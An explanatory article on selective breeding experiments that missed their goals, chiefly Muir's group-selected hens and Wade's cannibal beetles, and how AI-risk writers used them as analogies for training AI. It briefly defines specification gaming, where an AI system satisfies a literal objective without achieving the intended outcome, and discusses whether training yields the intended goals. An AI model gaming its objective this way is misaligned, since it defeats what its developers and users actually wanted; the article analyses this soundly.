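# Selective breeding experiments with unintended results, and what they show about optimizing a measured criterion

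## How does selective breeding work, and how can it miss its goal?

In selective breeding, also called artificial selection, people choose which organisms reproduce according to a rule they set. Farmers use it on livestock and crops, and biologists use it on laboratory stocks of insects and other animals. The same method works on molecules and computer programs, provided that they vary and that copies resemble their originals. Selective breeding has a long record of success. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, gives growth rate in pigs and broiler chickens and egg number in laying hens as typical examples. Sometimes, though, the measured trait improves but the resulting animals are not what the breeder wanted.

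Selection can change a population only if three conditions hold. *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a chapter of an open LibreTexts textbook, lists them for evolution in general: individuals differ in a trait, the difference affects which of them survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit it. In artificial selection, a person creates the second condition by choosing which individuals breed. A poultry breeder who wants more eggs, for example, might count how many each hen lays in a year, breed the best layers, and repeat the process with their daughters and later generations.

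Selective breeding works largely through repetition, because small genetic changes add up. Egg number depends on many genes, which come in variants (alleles) that push the trait slightly up or down. In a simulation that LibreTexts describes, the average individual carries 100 "up" alleles before selection. The survivors average 108, and so do their offspring. The share of "up" alleles has risen only from 50 to 54 percent, so plenty of variation remains for the next round. Over many rounds, a population can move far outside its original range. Plant breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, when the kernels averaged 4.7 percent oil. By 2004, the high line averaged 22.1 percent. Oil content in another line, which they selected for low oil, fell quickly until it neared zero and could fall little further.

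### The criterion and the goal

The Illinois breeders measured the same trait they wanted to change, oil, but in many breeding programmes the two differ. The breeding goal is what the breeder wants, such as many eggs from a whole cage of healthy hens. The selection criterion is the measurement used to choose parents, such as one hen's egg count. *How economic weights translate into genetic and phenotypic progress, and vice versa* says that the goal settles "where to go" and the breeding programme "how to get there", and that the goal comes from outside the programme. A programme can therefore run exactly as planned and still produce a flock the breeder did not want.

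Breeders often have good reasons for measuring something other than what they want. Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* mentions meat quality, which breeders cannot measure directly without killing the animal, and milk yield, which they cannot measure in bulls. In both cases, they have to judge a candidate by its relatives. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) also observe in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* that welfare traits such as pecking, bone strength and disease resistance are often expensive or difficult to measure, and that poultry breeders generally define such traits poorly and rarely record them.

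Large programmes try to close the gap with an index, a single score that combines several pieces of information about an animal. *Selection index theory for populations under directional and stabilizing selection* describes the goal as total merit, meaning suitability for the breed's intended use, and the index as a prediction of how breeding from an animal would affect the breed's profit. In *Methods and consequences of including reduction in greenhouse gas emission*, the index weights for beef cattle depend on how the measured traits vary together with the traits in the goal, and on the economic value the breeder gives each trait in the goal. A trait with no economic value adds nothing to an animal's score, however much the trait changes.

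The breeder also has to decide whether to select individuals or groups. In individual selection, the breeder chooses parents by their own performance. In group selection, the breeder keeps or rejects whole groups by the group's performance, and so might keep every hen from the best cages and none from the worst. Biologists have argued for decades over whether group selection matters in the wild, and *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports that most consider the conditions for it too rare. This dispute doesn't affect breeders, because they can choose to select by group.

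### The breeder's equation

How much a trait changes in one generation depends on how strictly the breeder selects parents and how much of the parents' advantage their offspring inherit. Heritability measures the second factor. It is the share of the trait's total variance (V_P) that is due to additive genetic differences (V_A) and so responds to selection, written h² = V_A/V_P. Additive gene effects sum, while other effects depend on particular combinations of genes, which reproduction breaks up.

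A heritability of 0.3 for egg number means that 30 percent of the variance among the hens of a particular flock comes from additive genetic differences between them, not that genes produce 30 percent of a hen's eggs. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, which traces the term to agricultural breeding in the 1930s, describes treating heritability as a property of the trait itself as a common error. The heritability of egg number varies with the population and the stage of laying, and *Genetic Architecture of Egg Production Traits in Chickens*, a systematic review, gives a general range of 0.17 to 0.36. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Egg Production and Clutch Traits* reports 0.26 to 0.34 in the Lindian breed. Estimates for seven lines of meat-type chickens in *A significant quantitative trait locus on chromosome Z* run from 0.034 to 0.258, though the lowest comes from only 224 hens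 and has a standard error several times its size. The next lowest is 0.153.

The breeder's equation puts the two quantities together:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the average of the offspring minus that same population average. If a flock averages 200 eggs a year and the chosen parents average 230, S is 30. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the next generation should average 209 eggs.

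The offspring do not inherit the other 21 eggs of their parents' advantage. Some of the chosen hens had good genes for laying, and some had a better spot in the house or a healthy year, and the breeder cannot tell which from the egg count alone. If heritability and the selection differential stayed constant, each further generation would add another nine eggs. Walsh and Lynch caution that predictions are reasonably good for the first few generations and much less so later, because selection changes the genetic variation on which the next response depends.

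The figure of 209 holds only if fathers and mothers are equally select, but cocks lay no eggs, so the breeder can't choose them by their own laying. If the breeder chose only the hens and took cocks at random, the selection differential would be halved and the daughters would average 204.5. Using full brothers of the best hens recovers part of the loss. By Walsh and Lynch's formula, with equally strict selection in both sexes, the response is three quarters of the full value, which brings the flock average to just under 207.

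The equation can also be used to estimate heritability from a measured response. In the Illinois maize of 1897, the average oil content was 4.78 percent, the 24 individuals chosen for breeding averaged 5.2 percent, and their offspring averaged 5.1 percent. Dividing the response (0.32) by the differential (0.42) gives a heritability of about 0.76, far higher than for eggs.

This formula depends on several assumptions. The offspring's average must rise linearly with the parents' average. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, shows how this assumption can fail unnoticed. In a population that mixes two genetic types, the trait can follow what looks like an ordinary bell curve while the ratio of response to differential changes with the breeder's cut-off. The population must also not be changing for other reasons, and the environment must not favour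 different genetic types in different places. Finally, the chosen parents must leave equal numbers of offspring, or the breeder must correct for the difference. In one of Walsh and Lynch's examples, the least exceptional of five chosen parents leave the most young, which reduces the expected response from 2.1 units to 1.41.

For animals that live together, another assumption matters more than these. The equation treats an animal's performance as the sum of the effects of its own genes and of an environment that contains no genes, so it assumes that one hen's egg count does not depend on the genes of the hens beside her. McGlothlin (2016), in *Social Effects*, explains why this assumption fails in a group. A hen's companions are part of her environment and have heritable traits, so part of her environment evolves as the flock does. An indirect genetic effect is the effect of one animal's genes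 on the performance of the animals around it. Muir and colleagues point out that the standard statistical methods of livestock breeding gave the best possible weights to individual and family records only if no such effects existed. Where they exist, the flock in the example may miss 209 by a wide margin and can even end up below 200.

### Four ways of missing the goal

Selection can fail by producing little or no change. Maize breeders who chose single plants by their yield made very poor progress until about 1960, because differences in the soil and other conditions masked the genetic differences. When breeders compared plants only with others in the same block of a field, they achieved gains of about 4 percent a year. Selection can also fail when it raises the measured criterion generation after generation but the outcome breeders want stays the same or gets worse.

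A more general form of the breeder's equation, also in Walsh and Lynch, shows how that is possible:

response in the goal = intensity × accuracy × usable genetic variation

Intensity measures how strict the selection is, in standard deviations. Keeping the best quarter of a population gives an intensity of 1.27, and keeping the best 5 percent gives 2.06. Accuracy is the correlation between the criterion and an animal's breeding value for the goal (the worth of the genes it passes on). If that correlation is zero, stricter selection doesn't help. If it is negative, selection moves the population away from the goal, and does so about 1.6 times as fast when breeders keep the best 5 percent instead of the best quarter.

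A weak or negative correlation can come about in several ways. The four categories below are this reference's own, not from a genetics textbook, and a case can belong to more than one.

The criterion may leave out a trait that matters. A pig breeder who selects for growth alone might, after ten generations, have very fast-growing pigs with bad legs. Some of the genes that speed growth may also weaken legs, so selecting for growth makes the legs worse. Geneticists call this change in an unselected trait a correlated response. The breeder can add the missing trait to the selection index, but how well this works depends on how well the trait is measured. Muir and colleagues relay a warning about dairy cattle, where the genetic trends for metabolic, reproductive, claw and leg diseases were unfavourable even though breeders gave some weight to rough measures of calving ease and disease.

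An animal may also score well at its companions' expense. For example, a hen might drive her cagemates from the feeder, lay more eggs than they do, and be chosen for breeding as a result. Her egg count is accurate, but the breeder wanted more eggs from the whole cage, and her count leaves out the eggs that her cagemates failed to lay. *Associative Effects*, a later chapter of Walsh and Lynch's textbook, treats total production per cage as the key quantity in ordinary poultry keeping and warns that selecting hens on their individual records may lower it.

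Selection can also miss its goal when the breeder tests animals in one environment and farmers keep them in another. Suppose a breeder picks cows that are kept in a barn on rich feed, and sells their calves to hill farms, where a hardier type would have given more milk. This is a genotype-by-environment interaction, which means that the ranking of genetic types, or the spread between them, changes with the environment. A change in spread alone is fairly harmless, because the best animals in the barn are still the best on the hill, but a change in ranking means that the breeder kept the wrong cows. It is hard to know in advance how often this happens. Muir and colleagues leave to further research whether hens that get along better in battery cages as a result of selection will also get along better in floor pens.

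In the fourth kind, animals can pass the test without having the trait it was meant to detect. A breeder who keeps the sniffer dogs that stop at the right box may keep some that were watching the handler instead of smelling the box. Tests of temperament in poultry carry a similar risk. Muir and colleagues cite a comparison of a flighty, panic-prone strain of birds with a docile one. After a disturbance, the flighty birds' heart rates returned to normal sooner, which suggests that the docile birds may have been too frightened to move. A breeder who selected for stillness in the hope of calm could have been selecting for fear. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison shows only that birds can be still without being calm, not how often this happens.

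A 1963 barley study, recounted in *Associative Effects*, shows how these kinds of failure overlap. Wiebe and colleagues grew barley types in mixed plots and in plots of a single type. The types that yielded well in mixtures yielded less when grown alone, and the types that did poorly in mixtures had the highest yields alone. The textbook suggests that the winners in the mixed plots held back their neighbours, and that in a pure stand every neighbour is another such competitor. A breeder who chose the winners from mixed plots for farmers who sow a single variety would have rewarded gains at others' expense and tested the plants in one environment for use in another.

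Specification gaming, a term from writing on artificial intelligence, sounds much like these failures. It is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective people give an AI system without achieving the outcome they intended. The question is which of the four kinds of breeding case resemble it, and how closely.

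## How did rationalist writers use breeding experiments?

In November 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, published two posts on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Both are about selection experiments with unwelcome results, on flour beetles in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (7 November) and on laying hens in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (19 November). The blog's readers later gathered on the forum LessWrong, where people call the community "rationalist". Writers on AI have drawn on both posts ever since, though neither is chiefly about AI.

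### The beetles and the hope of restraint

The beetle post starts from a dispute in biology. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and other biologists believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky first explains why selection between individuals cannot produce such restraint. Foxes that breed freely leave more cubs than foxes that hold back, so restraint disappears even if every fox would be better off with it. Group selection seemed able to produce it. If foxes lived in mostly isolated groups, the restrained groups might survive famines that wiped out the others, and their descendants could settle the empty territory.

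Yudkowsky grants that this could happen but thinks the conditions are too demanding. Restrained foxes leave rabbits uneaten, and unrestrained foxes eat those as well. A gene for restraint can spread only if the benefit goes largely to other carriers of the gene. He writes the condition as

C/B < F_ST

Here C is what the restrained animal gives up, B is what the recipient gains, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and a random neighbour that benefits. If a fox gives up one cub and a neighbour gains ten, relatedness must exceed 0.1. Yudkowsky also cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3 percent, wholly altruistic groups are twice as fit as wholly selfish ones, and migrants replace a fifth of the animals that die. Altruists and selfish animals coexist under these conditions, but doubling either the group size or the fitness reduction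 lets the selfish type take over completely. In his account, observation settled the dispute because real predators did not restrain themselves.

About a decade later, the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions that rarely occur in nature by repeatedly selecting insect populations with few adults in the laboratory. According to Yudkowsky, the adults came to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", instead of breeding less.

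Yudkowsky draws a lesson about prediction from this. He argues that the biologists began with an appealing picture of natural harmony, looked for a mechanism that could produce it, and never asked what else that mechanism might favour. In his view, anyone who asked neutrally how selection could keep a population small would have thought of eating the young long before restraint. He recommends evolutionary biology as training for thinking about other "weird mindish processes", and one commenter asked whether readers were now prepared for him to discuss AI.

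If the beetles did what Yudkowsky reports, they show that restraint is not the only way to keep numbers down, but they don't show why biologists overlooked the other ways. Yudkowsky quotes none of the biologists he accuses, and his remark that the result is "massively obvious in retrospect" relies on hindsight. Some readers thought him too harsh, since elephants and lions do have few young at a time. He answered with a distinction from the biologist George Williams. An animal that has fewer young now in order to leave more over its lifetime serves its own reproduction, whereas the old theory needed animals that gave up offspring for the sake of others.

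### The hens and Enron

Yudkowsky took the hen example from GreyThumb, a blog that had compared animal breeding with the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company. GreyThumb relied on a 1995 paper by the poultry geneticist William Muir and D. L. Liggett about selecting hens for cages that hold several birds. *Superchickens*, a post on another blog, mentions a paper from 2000 in which Benjamin McGee Good had already cited Muir's work in a discussion of systems of interacting software agents. The post also mentions "a small rash of comparisons to chickens and Enron".

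The hen post begins with the success of ordinary breeding. Breeders chose the best individual performers, and milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again. Yudkowsky explains that hens in a shared cage are different because the best layer may have outproduced her cagemates by pecking them. He adds that hens bred by individual selection needed clipped beaks or separate cages, or they would peck one another to death. When researchers bred from the best groups instead, survival and egg output rose sharply within six generations.

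GreyThumb's and Yudkowsky's accounts differ. In GreyThumb's version, breeders got mean chickens and "actual productivity declined", so selection lowered the thing they were measuring. Yudkowsky writes that the individual programmes had been very successful at raising egg production but also did harm that the measure left out.

Enron, under Jeff Skilling, graded every employee each year, fired the lowest 10 percent, and gave the top performers large raises and bonuses. GreyThumb's author reasoned that traders, who sat almost elbow to elbow, had many ways to improve their own figures, some of which hurt their colleagues. The author concluded that Enron was selecting for aggression and dishonesty. The passage contains no figures on who stayed, who left or how they behaved, but its author was "sure" that traders could cheat and thought they "probably" gamed their colleagues too.

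One commenter objected that evolution isn't needed to explain what happened at Enron, because Skilling had set incentives that made what was best for a trader different from what was best for the company. Another replied that the yearly ranking was a selection criterion and that employees supplied the variation by changing how they worked. The objection is stronger, because Enron's traders could see what the ranking rewarded and act on it. A bonus alone would have given them reason to do so, even if the company had fired no one. A hen cannot adjust her behavior in response to her egg record, so a flock changes only because different birds become parents. The comparison still holds in a narrower sense, since a score for individuals leaves out their effects on one another.

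### How much can a breeder's selection do?

The title of the hen post compares the breeder to a sorcerer who summons a mindless god, and much of the text argues that this god would be weak. Yudkowsky writes that people look at a butterfly and conclude that evolution could make beautiful things for them too. They notice the pretty results and ignore the rest, much as the biologists did with the foxes. They also forget that a breeder gets only "*an* evolution", whose character and strength depend on the exact set-up, and that ten generations of 10 percent selection can't match 3.85 billion years of evolution.

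According to the breeder's equation, ten generations move the average by about five standard deviations if 10 percent means that the breeder keeps the best tenth of each sex, and if heritability stays at 0.3. That is a very large change in one trait, but far less than a new organ would require. A commenter who identified as an evolutionary biologist thought that Yudkowsky put too much weight on time. The commenter argued that life took most of its history to become multicellular mainly because there was little selection for it, and that simple multicellular forms can evolve quickly in the laboratory under strong selection.

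Yudkowsky also considers evolutionary algorithms, which breed designs or programs inside a computer, to be weak. They had produced a radio antenna better than a human design, but he judged in 2007 that they broke down on anything much more complicated and rarely beat simpler methods of search. He was thankful for these limits. He waits until the end to imagine a process with the full power of natural selection working in real time, which he says he would drop everything else to destroy. The hens therefore matter less to his argument about danger than later readers might suppose, because they show a weak selection process going wrong and he fears a strong one.

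In the comments, one reader wrote that artificial evolution gives you "exactly what the fitness function you've written asks for", even if you do not know what that is. A fitness function is the formula an evolutionary algorithm uses to score its candidates, and the selection criterion has the same role in breeding. Someone replied that you do not necessarily get even that. The breeders selected for eggs and got some, with side effects, but far fewer than they could have had. They could have kept eggs as the measure and selected groups of hens instead of individual hens. The replier added that the breeders might even have reduced egg production, if the hens had found enough ways to lay more that reduced other hens' laying by a larger amount.

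The disagreement depends partly on what "fitness function" covers. If it includes whether eggs are counted by hen or by cage, then selecting cages instead of hens changes the function, and the first comment is still correct. Yudkowsky took this view when he returned to the hens in 2009 and called individual laying the wrong criterion, because the farmer wants eggs from groups. But even a completely stated rule guarantees less than the first comment suggests. Choosing the best layers ensures only that the parents laid more than the hens the breeder rejected. Where hens affect one another's laying, the daughters may still lay fewer eggs.

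Another commenter doubted that the hen results apply widely, arguing that the experimenters had designed their study to bring out the effect and that cows, apples and wheat do not live packed into tiny cages. The commenter added that breeders usually ignore the effects of animals and plants on their neighbours, yet yields rise every year. Yields have indeed risen steadily, which is evidence against treating the hens as the normal result of breeding. But Wiebe's barley plots showed that the effect can occur in crops too. The evolutionary biologist in the same discussion also described plant breeders' small-plot trials as a form of group selection, which would mean that some of the steady gains already come from selecting groups.

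### Later uses of the two cases

*Selective processes bring tag-alongs (but not always!)* (2009), by Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, links to the hen post as related reading but doesn't use hens or beetles as examples. They imagine drawing ten objects from a bucket and keeping the one with the most polka dots. If the spotted objects in that bucket also tend to be red, the chosen object will probably be red too, but with a different bucket it might not be. Among ordinary students, the best scorer on an algebra exam probably understands algebra, but may only have memorized the answers if the teacher released the questions beforehand.

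The result therefore depends on the candidates as well as the criterion, and the trait that comes with the selected one may be the trait the selector wants. This helps explain why selection works as often as it does, a question the hen post leaves open. A commenter asked for a clearer distinction between two situations. In one, you want A, select for A and get B too, as when a pig breeder selects for growth and also gets bad legs. In the other, you want B but select for A because A is easier to reach, as with the exam.

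The hen story became simpler. In 2011, *[SEQ RERUN] Conjuring an Evolution to Serve You* reprinted a summary from the LessWrong wiki in which such hens "must be housed in individual cages". The summary left out the alternative of clipping their beaks.

Zack M. Davis used both cases in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), an imagined dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist about AI, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir argues that training an AI system for a goal need not produce a system with that goal, because natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, yet people ended up wanting other things. Simplicia answers that even selective breeding "basically works", since people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir replies with the cannibal beetles and the bullying hens.

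Simplicia accepts both examples but disputes what follows from them. She says cannibalism may be the simplest inherited change that keeps an insect population small, and bullying may be the simplest that lets a hen lay more than her neighbours. She thinks either result would surprise only a breeder who had not thought carefully about what the selection favoured, and she concludes that people can learn to choose their set-ups responsibly. Davis does not give her an example of someone who predicted such a result, which would have strengthened her case. If the commenter who said that researchers designed the hen experiment to bring out the effect is right, that experiment is such an example.

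Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses the beetles differently. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), he describes a fundamental mistrust of nature, and of intelligence on its own, that he finds in Yudkowsky's writing. He mentions the beetles, as "baby-eaters", alongside parasitic wasps, old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out, and the aliens of a Yudkowsky story who eat their own children and consider it good. Carlsmith reports in a footnote that he could not find the cannibalism result in the paper that Yudkowsky cited. This matters less for his purpose than for Yudkowsky's, because the wasps can illustrate nature's indifference just as well. Yudkowsky's argument about the biologists' failed prediction depends on the beetles having behaved as described.

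LessWrong authors were still linking to the beetle post in 2026, including in an introduction to AI alignment that January, but by then the main argument had shifted to natural selection. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the fourth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *Resources for Chapter 4*, the book's online supplement, the chapter deals with how natural selection differs from gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their internal numbers. One LessWrong reader reported finding no answer in the supplement to the objection that selective breeding works.

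A critic of the book developed that objection in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. The critic argues that dogs adapted to the surroundings people built for them and did not become maximizers of genetic fitness in every possible environment. AI systems likewise learn behaviour suited to the situations in their training. On this view, the useful comparison is between how well breeders get the animals they want and how well developers get the model they want from the training data they choose. Yudkowsky used breeding in 2007 to show how selection goes wrong, but his critics now cite it as a process that people steer fairly well.

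## What did the Purdue hen experiment show?

GreyThumb and Yudkowsky's hen example comes from an experiment that William Muir began in 1982 at Purdue University in Indiana. Muir wanted hens that could share a large cage without killing one another. Egg farmers mostly dealt with the killing by trimming beaks, cutting off the end so that pecks did less damage. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Muir says that trimming was costly and painful for the birds, and that he proposed group selection instead. Several colleagues laughed at him because they had learned that group selection doesn't work, and his former doctoral supervisor thought he was risking his tenure.

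Muir replied that the usual objections to group selection apply to nature. A breeder sets the size of the groups, fills them with relatives, keeps migrants out and chooses which animals mate. These are much the same conditions that Yudkowsky considered too demanding for wild foxes to meet.

### Selecting whole families

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, started from a synthetic line (a stock made by crossing several others) of White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. He housed the daughters of each cock (a sire family) together in a cage with their beaks intact, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. According to *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, a 1994 press report in The Christian Science Monitor, he recorded both egg production and deaths for each group and bred only from the families that did best. A hen that drove her sisters from the feeder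 could therefore help her family's chances only if she gained more eggs than they lost.

For comparison, Muir kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds as the selected line, so that chance would change the two lines' genes at a similar rate. He housed the control hens one to a cage.

According to the abstract of the 1996 paper, yearly mortality in the selected line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 percent among control hens living alone. Over the same generations, average survival rose from 169 days of the year to 348. Eggs per hen housed, an average over all the hens that started the year, including those that died, rose from 91 to 237. Egg weight did not change.

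Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer in groups, and the rest came from faster laying. Living hens laid on 52 percent of days in the second generation and on 68 percent in the sixth. At the second generation's rate, hens living 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs each, so longer survival alone accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 additional eggs.

A 1998 review by Muir and the poultry scientist J. V. Craig puts initial survival at 160 days, close to the earlier figure, but initial mortality at only 30.6 percent. Those two numbers cannot both describe the same year. If 30.6 percent of the hens had died, the other 69.4 percent would have lived all 365 days, and average survival would be at least 253 days even if all the hens that died had done so on the first day. The 68 percent mortality in the 1996 abstract is consistent with the abstract's survival figure and is probably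 correct.

Muir was most surprised by how quickly survival improved, with most of the gain coming by the third generation. In the interview he says that the response in the first few generations was larger than the selection differential, so the heritability estimated from their ratio was greater than 1. When he mentioned this at a European university, the audience told him that it was impossible by definition. Heritability as a share of variance cannot exceed 1, but the ratio of response to differential can if indirect genetic effects add to the response, and Muir thinks they did. Many of his colleagues suspected a single gene with a large effect.

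Better feed, lighting or handling could also have contributed to the fall in deaths between the second generation and the sixth. The experiment can't rule this out because the control hens lived alone. Up to the sixth generation, Muir had no unselected hens in shared cages to compare with the selected ones.

### Three stocks in the same cages

Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper with the same main title, compared the seventh generation of the selected line with the control line and a commercial strain of White Leghorns. They kept hens of all three stocks, with intact beaks, in both single-hen and 12-hen cages, and never mixed stocks in a cage. The 1998 review gives the deaths by 58 weeks of age.

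| Stock | Origin | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-hen cages | Fighting and threats in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | A breeding company's strain | 89% | Most |
| Control | Unselected | 54% | Intermediate |
| Selected | Bred from the control stock by family performance | 20% | Least |

The 34-percentage-point difference between the control and the selected line is the best evidence that group selection worked. The two lines had the same ancestors and lived in the same kind of cage at the same time, so neither ancestry nor a change in husbandry can explain it. Muir had only one selected line, and two small lines can diverge by chance, but a difference this large in the direction he selected for is unlikely to be mostly luck.

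The comparison also weakens Muir's suggestion, in the 1996 abstract, that group selection might have made beak trimming unnecessary. He based this on the finding that selected hens in shared cages died no more often than control hens living alone. A generation later, in cages of 12, one in five selected hens had died by 58 weeks. Few farmers would accept that loss, although it was far lower than in the other two stocks.

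The three stocks rank in the same order for deaths as for fighting, which fits the idea that aggression killed the hens but doesn't prove it. Ian Duncan, a researcher at the University of Guelph, told The Christian Science Monitor that fierce pecking has less to do with aggression than with misdirected feeding behaviour, because caged birds come to mistake their neighbours for food. Other results from Craig and Muir make it hard to call the selected line simply peaceful. When they set pairs of birds against each other, selected hens did no better or worse than control hens, but selected cocks were more aggressive than control cocks and tended to dominate them. Muir had selected for low losses and high output in cages of sisters, and the birds became less quarrelsome in those cages, but not in every setting.

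Each cage held a single stock, so the experiment doesn't show how the selected hens would fare among hens from another stock. An example from Muir's interview suggests this can matter. Muir said that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used similar methods and saw rapid gains in welfare. New owners then dropped the group-selected lines, complaining that these pigs got beaten up when mixed with ordinary ones.

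### Why the best layers died

In single cages, by contrast, the commercial strain laid more eggs than either other stock, and no hen of any stock died of cannibalism. When housed together, the commercial hens were the least likely to survive, and the loss of almost nine in ten kept the number of eggs per hen housed low.

This looks like a genotype-by-environment interaction, as with the cows tested in a barn and kept on a hill. If type A hens lay 280 eggs alone and 120 in a shared cage, while type B hens lay 250 and 220, a breeder who tests hens alone will choose A, even though B lays more in shared cages. The hens' behaviour also showed an interaction. Young adult hens of the three stocks behaved alike when housed alone, but in the 12-hen cages they differed in six of the 12 kinds of behaviour that Craig and Muir recorded.

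When several hens share a cage, nobody can tell which of them laid an egg. Muir says in the interview that egg companies therefore moved their test hens into individual cages. This gave them the individual records they needed for best linear unbiased prediction, the statistical method then in favour, which combines an animal's own record with those of its relatives. He says the companies made little progress this way. Muir had already pointed out in 1996 that many commercial breeders measured hens in single cages, and so selected birds in one environment for use in another.

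A hen tested alone has no cagemates to peck or drive from the feeder, so she gains nothing by bullying. If the commercial strain came from such a programme, bullying cannot have helped its ancestors get selected as parents. That would count against the usual explanation of the hens' violence, in which the best layer in each cage is the worst bully. Breeders could not learn from the test how a hen treated others, so the commercial result looks more like a case of testing in the wrong environment than of an animal scoring well at its companions' expense.

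Some process must still have made the commercial hens more dangerous than the control hens, and there are at least two possible explanations. In National Geographic's podcast *The problem with superchickens* (2022), the host says the genes behind high egg output also make hens aggressive, and Muir calls this "the only explanation". But breeders who test hens alone never see the killers and so never remove them, and farmers who trim beaks have less reason to complain about them. A strain could therefore keep a strong tendency to peck that it began with, or gain one by chance, even if pecking and laying were not linked.

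### When does testing hens alone work?

A single-cage test can still be useful. In a 1985 paper, Muir examined how efficiently a breeder could improve hens for colony cages, which hold several birds, by selecting on their production in single-bird cages. With equally strict selection, the standard formula for this kind of comparison is

relative efficiency = r_G × (accuracy in single cages / accuracy in shared cages)

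Here r_G is the genetic correlation between performance alone and performance in a group. It is 1 if the genes that help a hen alone help equally in a group, and negative if they tend to harm performance in a group. Accuracy is how well a record reflects the genes for performance in the environment where the breeder took the record.

Suppose that records from single cages are 1.2 times as accurate as those from shared cages, because the breeder knows which hen laid each egg. With a genetic correlation of 0.9, the relative efficiency is 1.08, so testing hens alone is slightly better even for farmers who use shared cages. With a correlation of 0.5, the relative efficiency is 0.6, so the breeder makes 40% less progress than by testing hens in shared cages. With a negative correlation, each round of selection makes the flock worse in shared cages. The three-stock comparison cannot be used to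 estimate the correlation, because that requires records of many families within one stock in both kinds of cage.

*Estimation of genetic parameters based on individual and group mean records* addresses this question more directly, and its conclusion favours the companies. It found higher heritabilities for individual records than for group averages, and ranked sires almost identically on both. It therefore reports no genotype-by-environment interaction and concludes that selecting hens on their own records in single cages could work well. This needn't contradict Muir's result, because an interaction found in one stock and pair of environments may be absent in another. Where hens seldom injure one another, because of their genes or trimmed beaks, a hen that lays well alone will usually lay well in a group.

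### What the commercial strain cannot prove

The commercial strain and the control had different ancestors, so the gap between 89 and 54 percent reflects both the company's selection and any differences that existed before that selection began. To separate the two, a researcher would have to start several lines from one flock, select some on individual egg counts in single cages, leave others unselected, and then move them all into shared cages.

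More than half of the control hens were also dead by 58 weeks, though Muir had not selected them for anything. Earlier breeders may have contributed to this, since White Leghorns are a laying breed. But intact beaks and a cage of 12 were enough to kill most of these hens without further selection, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the commercial hens' 89 percent mortality to selection for eggs.

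Not all commercial birds behaved like this strain. In an earlier comparison of commercial stocks, Craig and Lee found one that had few deaths even without beak trimming. Muir's recollections in Prosocial World suggest how this could happen. One large company had copied a method from maize breeding, in which breeders plant the seed of each ear in its own row and judge the row as a whole. The company kept half-sisters together and selected among families, and so unintentionally bred hens that got along. Muir says he talked the company out of switching to individual cages, and he credits its later success largely to better survival. The company that supplied his commercial birds rejected his advice and, he says, did not flourish. He gives no figures for either company, and firms succeed or fail for many reasons, but his account makes it hard to treat one strain as typical of the industry.

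### The experiment in popular accounts

Wilson's introduction to the interview describes a different experiment. In his version, Muir kept nine hens to a cage and bred the next generation from the most productive hen in each. After several generations, he had "a strain of psychopaths" and egg production had collapsed. A photograph shows a cage with three survivors, bare of feathers. In a parallel experiment, Muir bred from all the hens in the best cages and raised egg production by 160 percent.

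The 160 percent figure is correct, since 237 eggs are 2.6 times 91. But the published experiment had no line bred from the best layer in each cage. Its three stocks were a line selected by family, an unselected control and a company's birds. Muir does not correct Wilson in the interview and says he expected the results, though in his own account of the work he mentions only group-selected hens and a poultry company "whose birds I used to demonstrate the results". He says the company was outraged that he had kept the birds in full light with untrimmed beaks.

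Hens did kill each other in some cages, and the story probably comes from the commercial birds. In the National Geographic podcast, the host says that Muir bred the top layers together for a few generations, and Muir then recalls a typical cage of 12 with four survivors. The three-stock comparison also used shared cages of 12, and a death rate of two thirds falls between its averages for the control and the commercial strain.

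Wilson also relies on the missing line when he answers colleagues who say the experiment shows only the effects of kinship, because the caged hens were sisters. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he argues that Muir used sisters in both methods, so kinship cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But without a published line selected by the first method, there is no such difference to explain. The published comparison between selected and control hens cannot settle the dispute either, because the groups Muir selected were also made up of relatives.

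Margaret Heffernan, a writer on management, told the story to a much larger audience in her TED talk *Forget the Pecking Order at Work* (Heffernan 2015). In her version, Muir leaves an average flock alone for six generations and puts the most productive hens into a "superflock", from which he breeds only the best layers. At the end, the average flock is healthy and lays far more eggs than before, while all but three of the superchickens are dead. Without selection, a flock should not improve so much. The dramatic gains came from the line that Muir selected by family, so Heffernan credits the control with the selected line's results and leaves out the selection that produced them. This seriously weakens her lesson that ordinary groups in companies do well if managers leave them alone, because more than half of the hens that Muir left unselected died when they had to share cages.

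*Down with the Pecking Order*, an article in the university's magazine, *Purdue Alumnus*, reduces the experiment to two cages of nine hens, one average and one full of prolific layers. It also quotes Muir's complaint that Heffernan gave the name "super" to the wrong birds. He considers the "super breed" to be the one in which all the birds get along.

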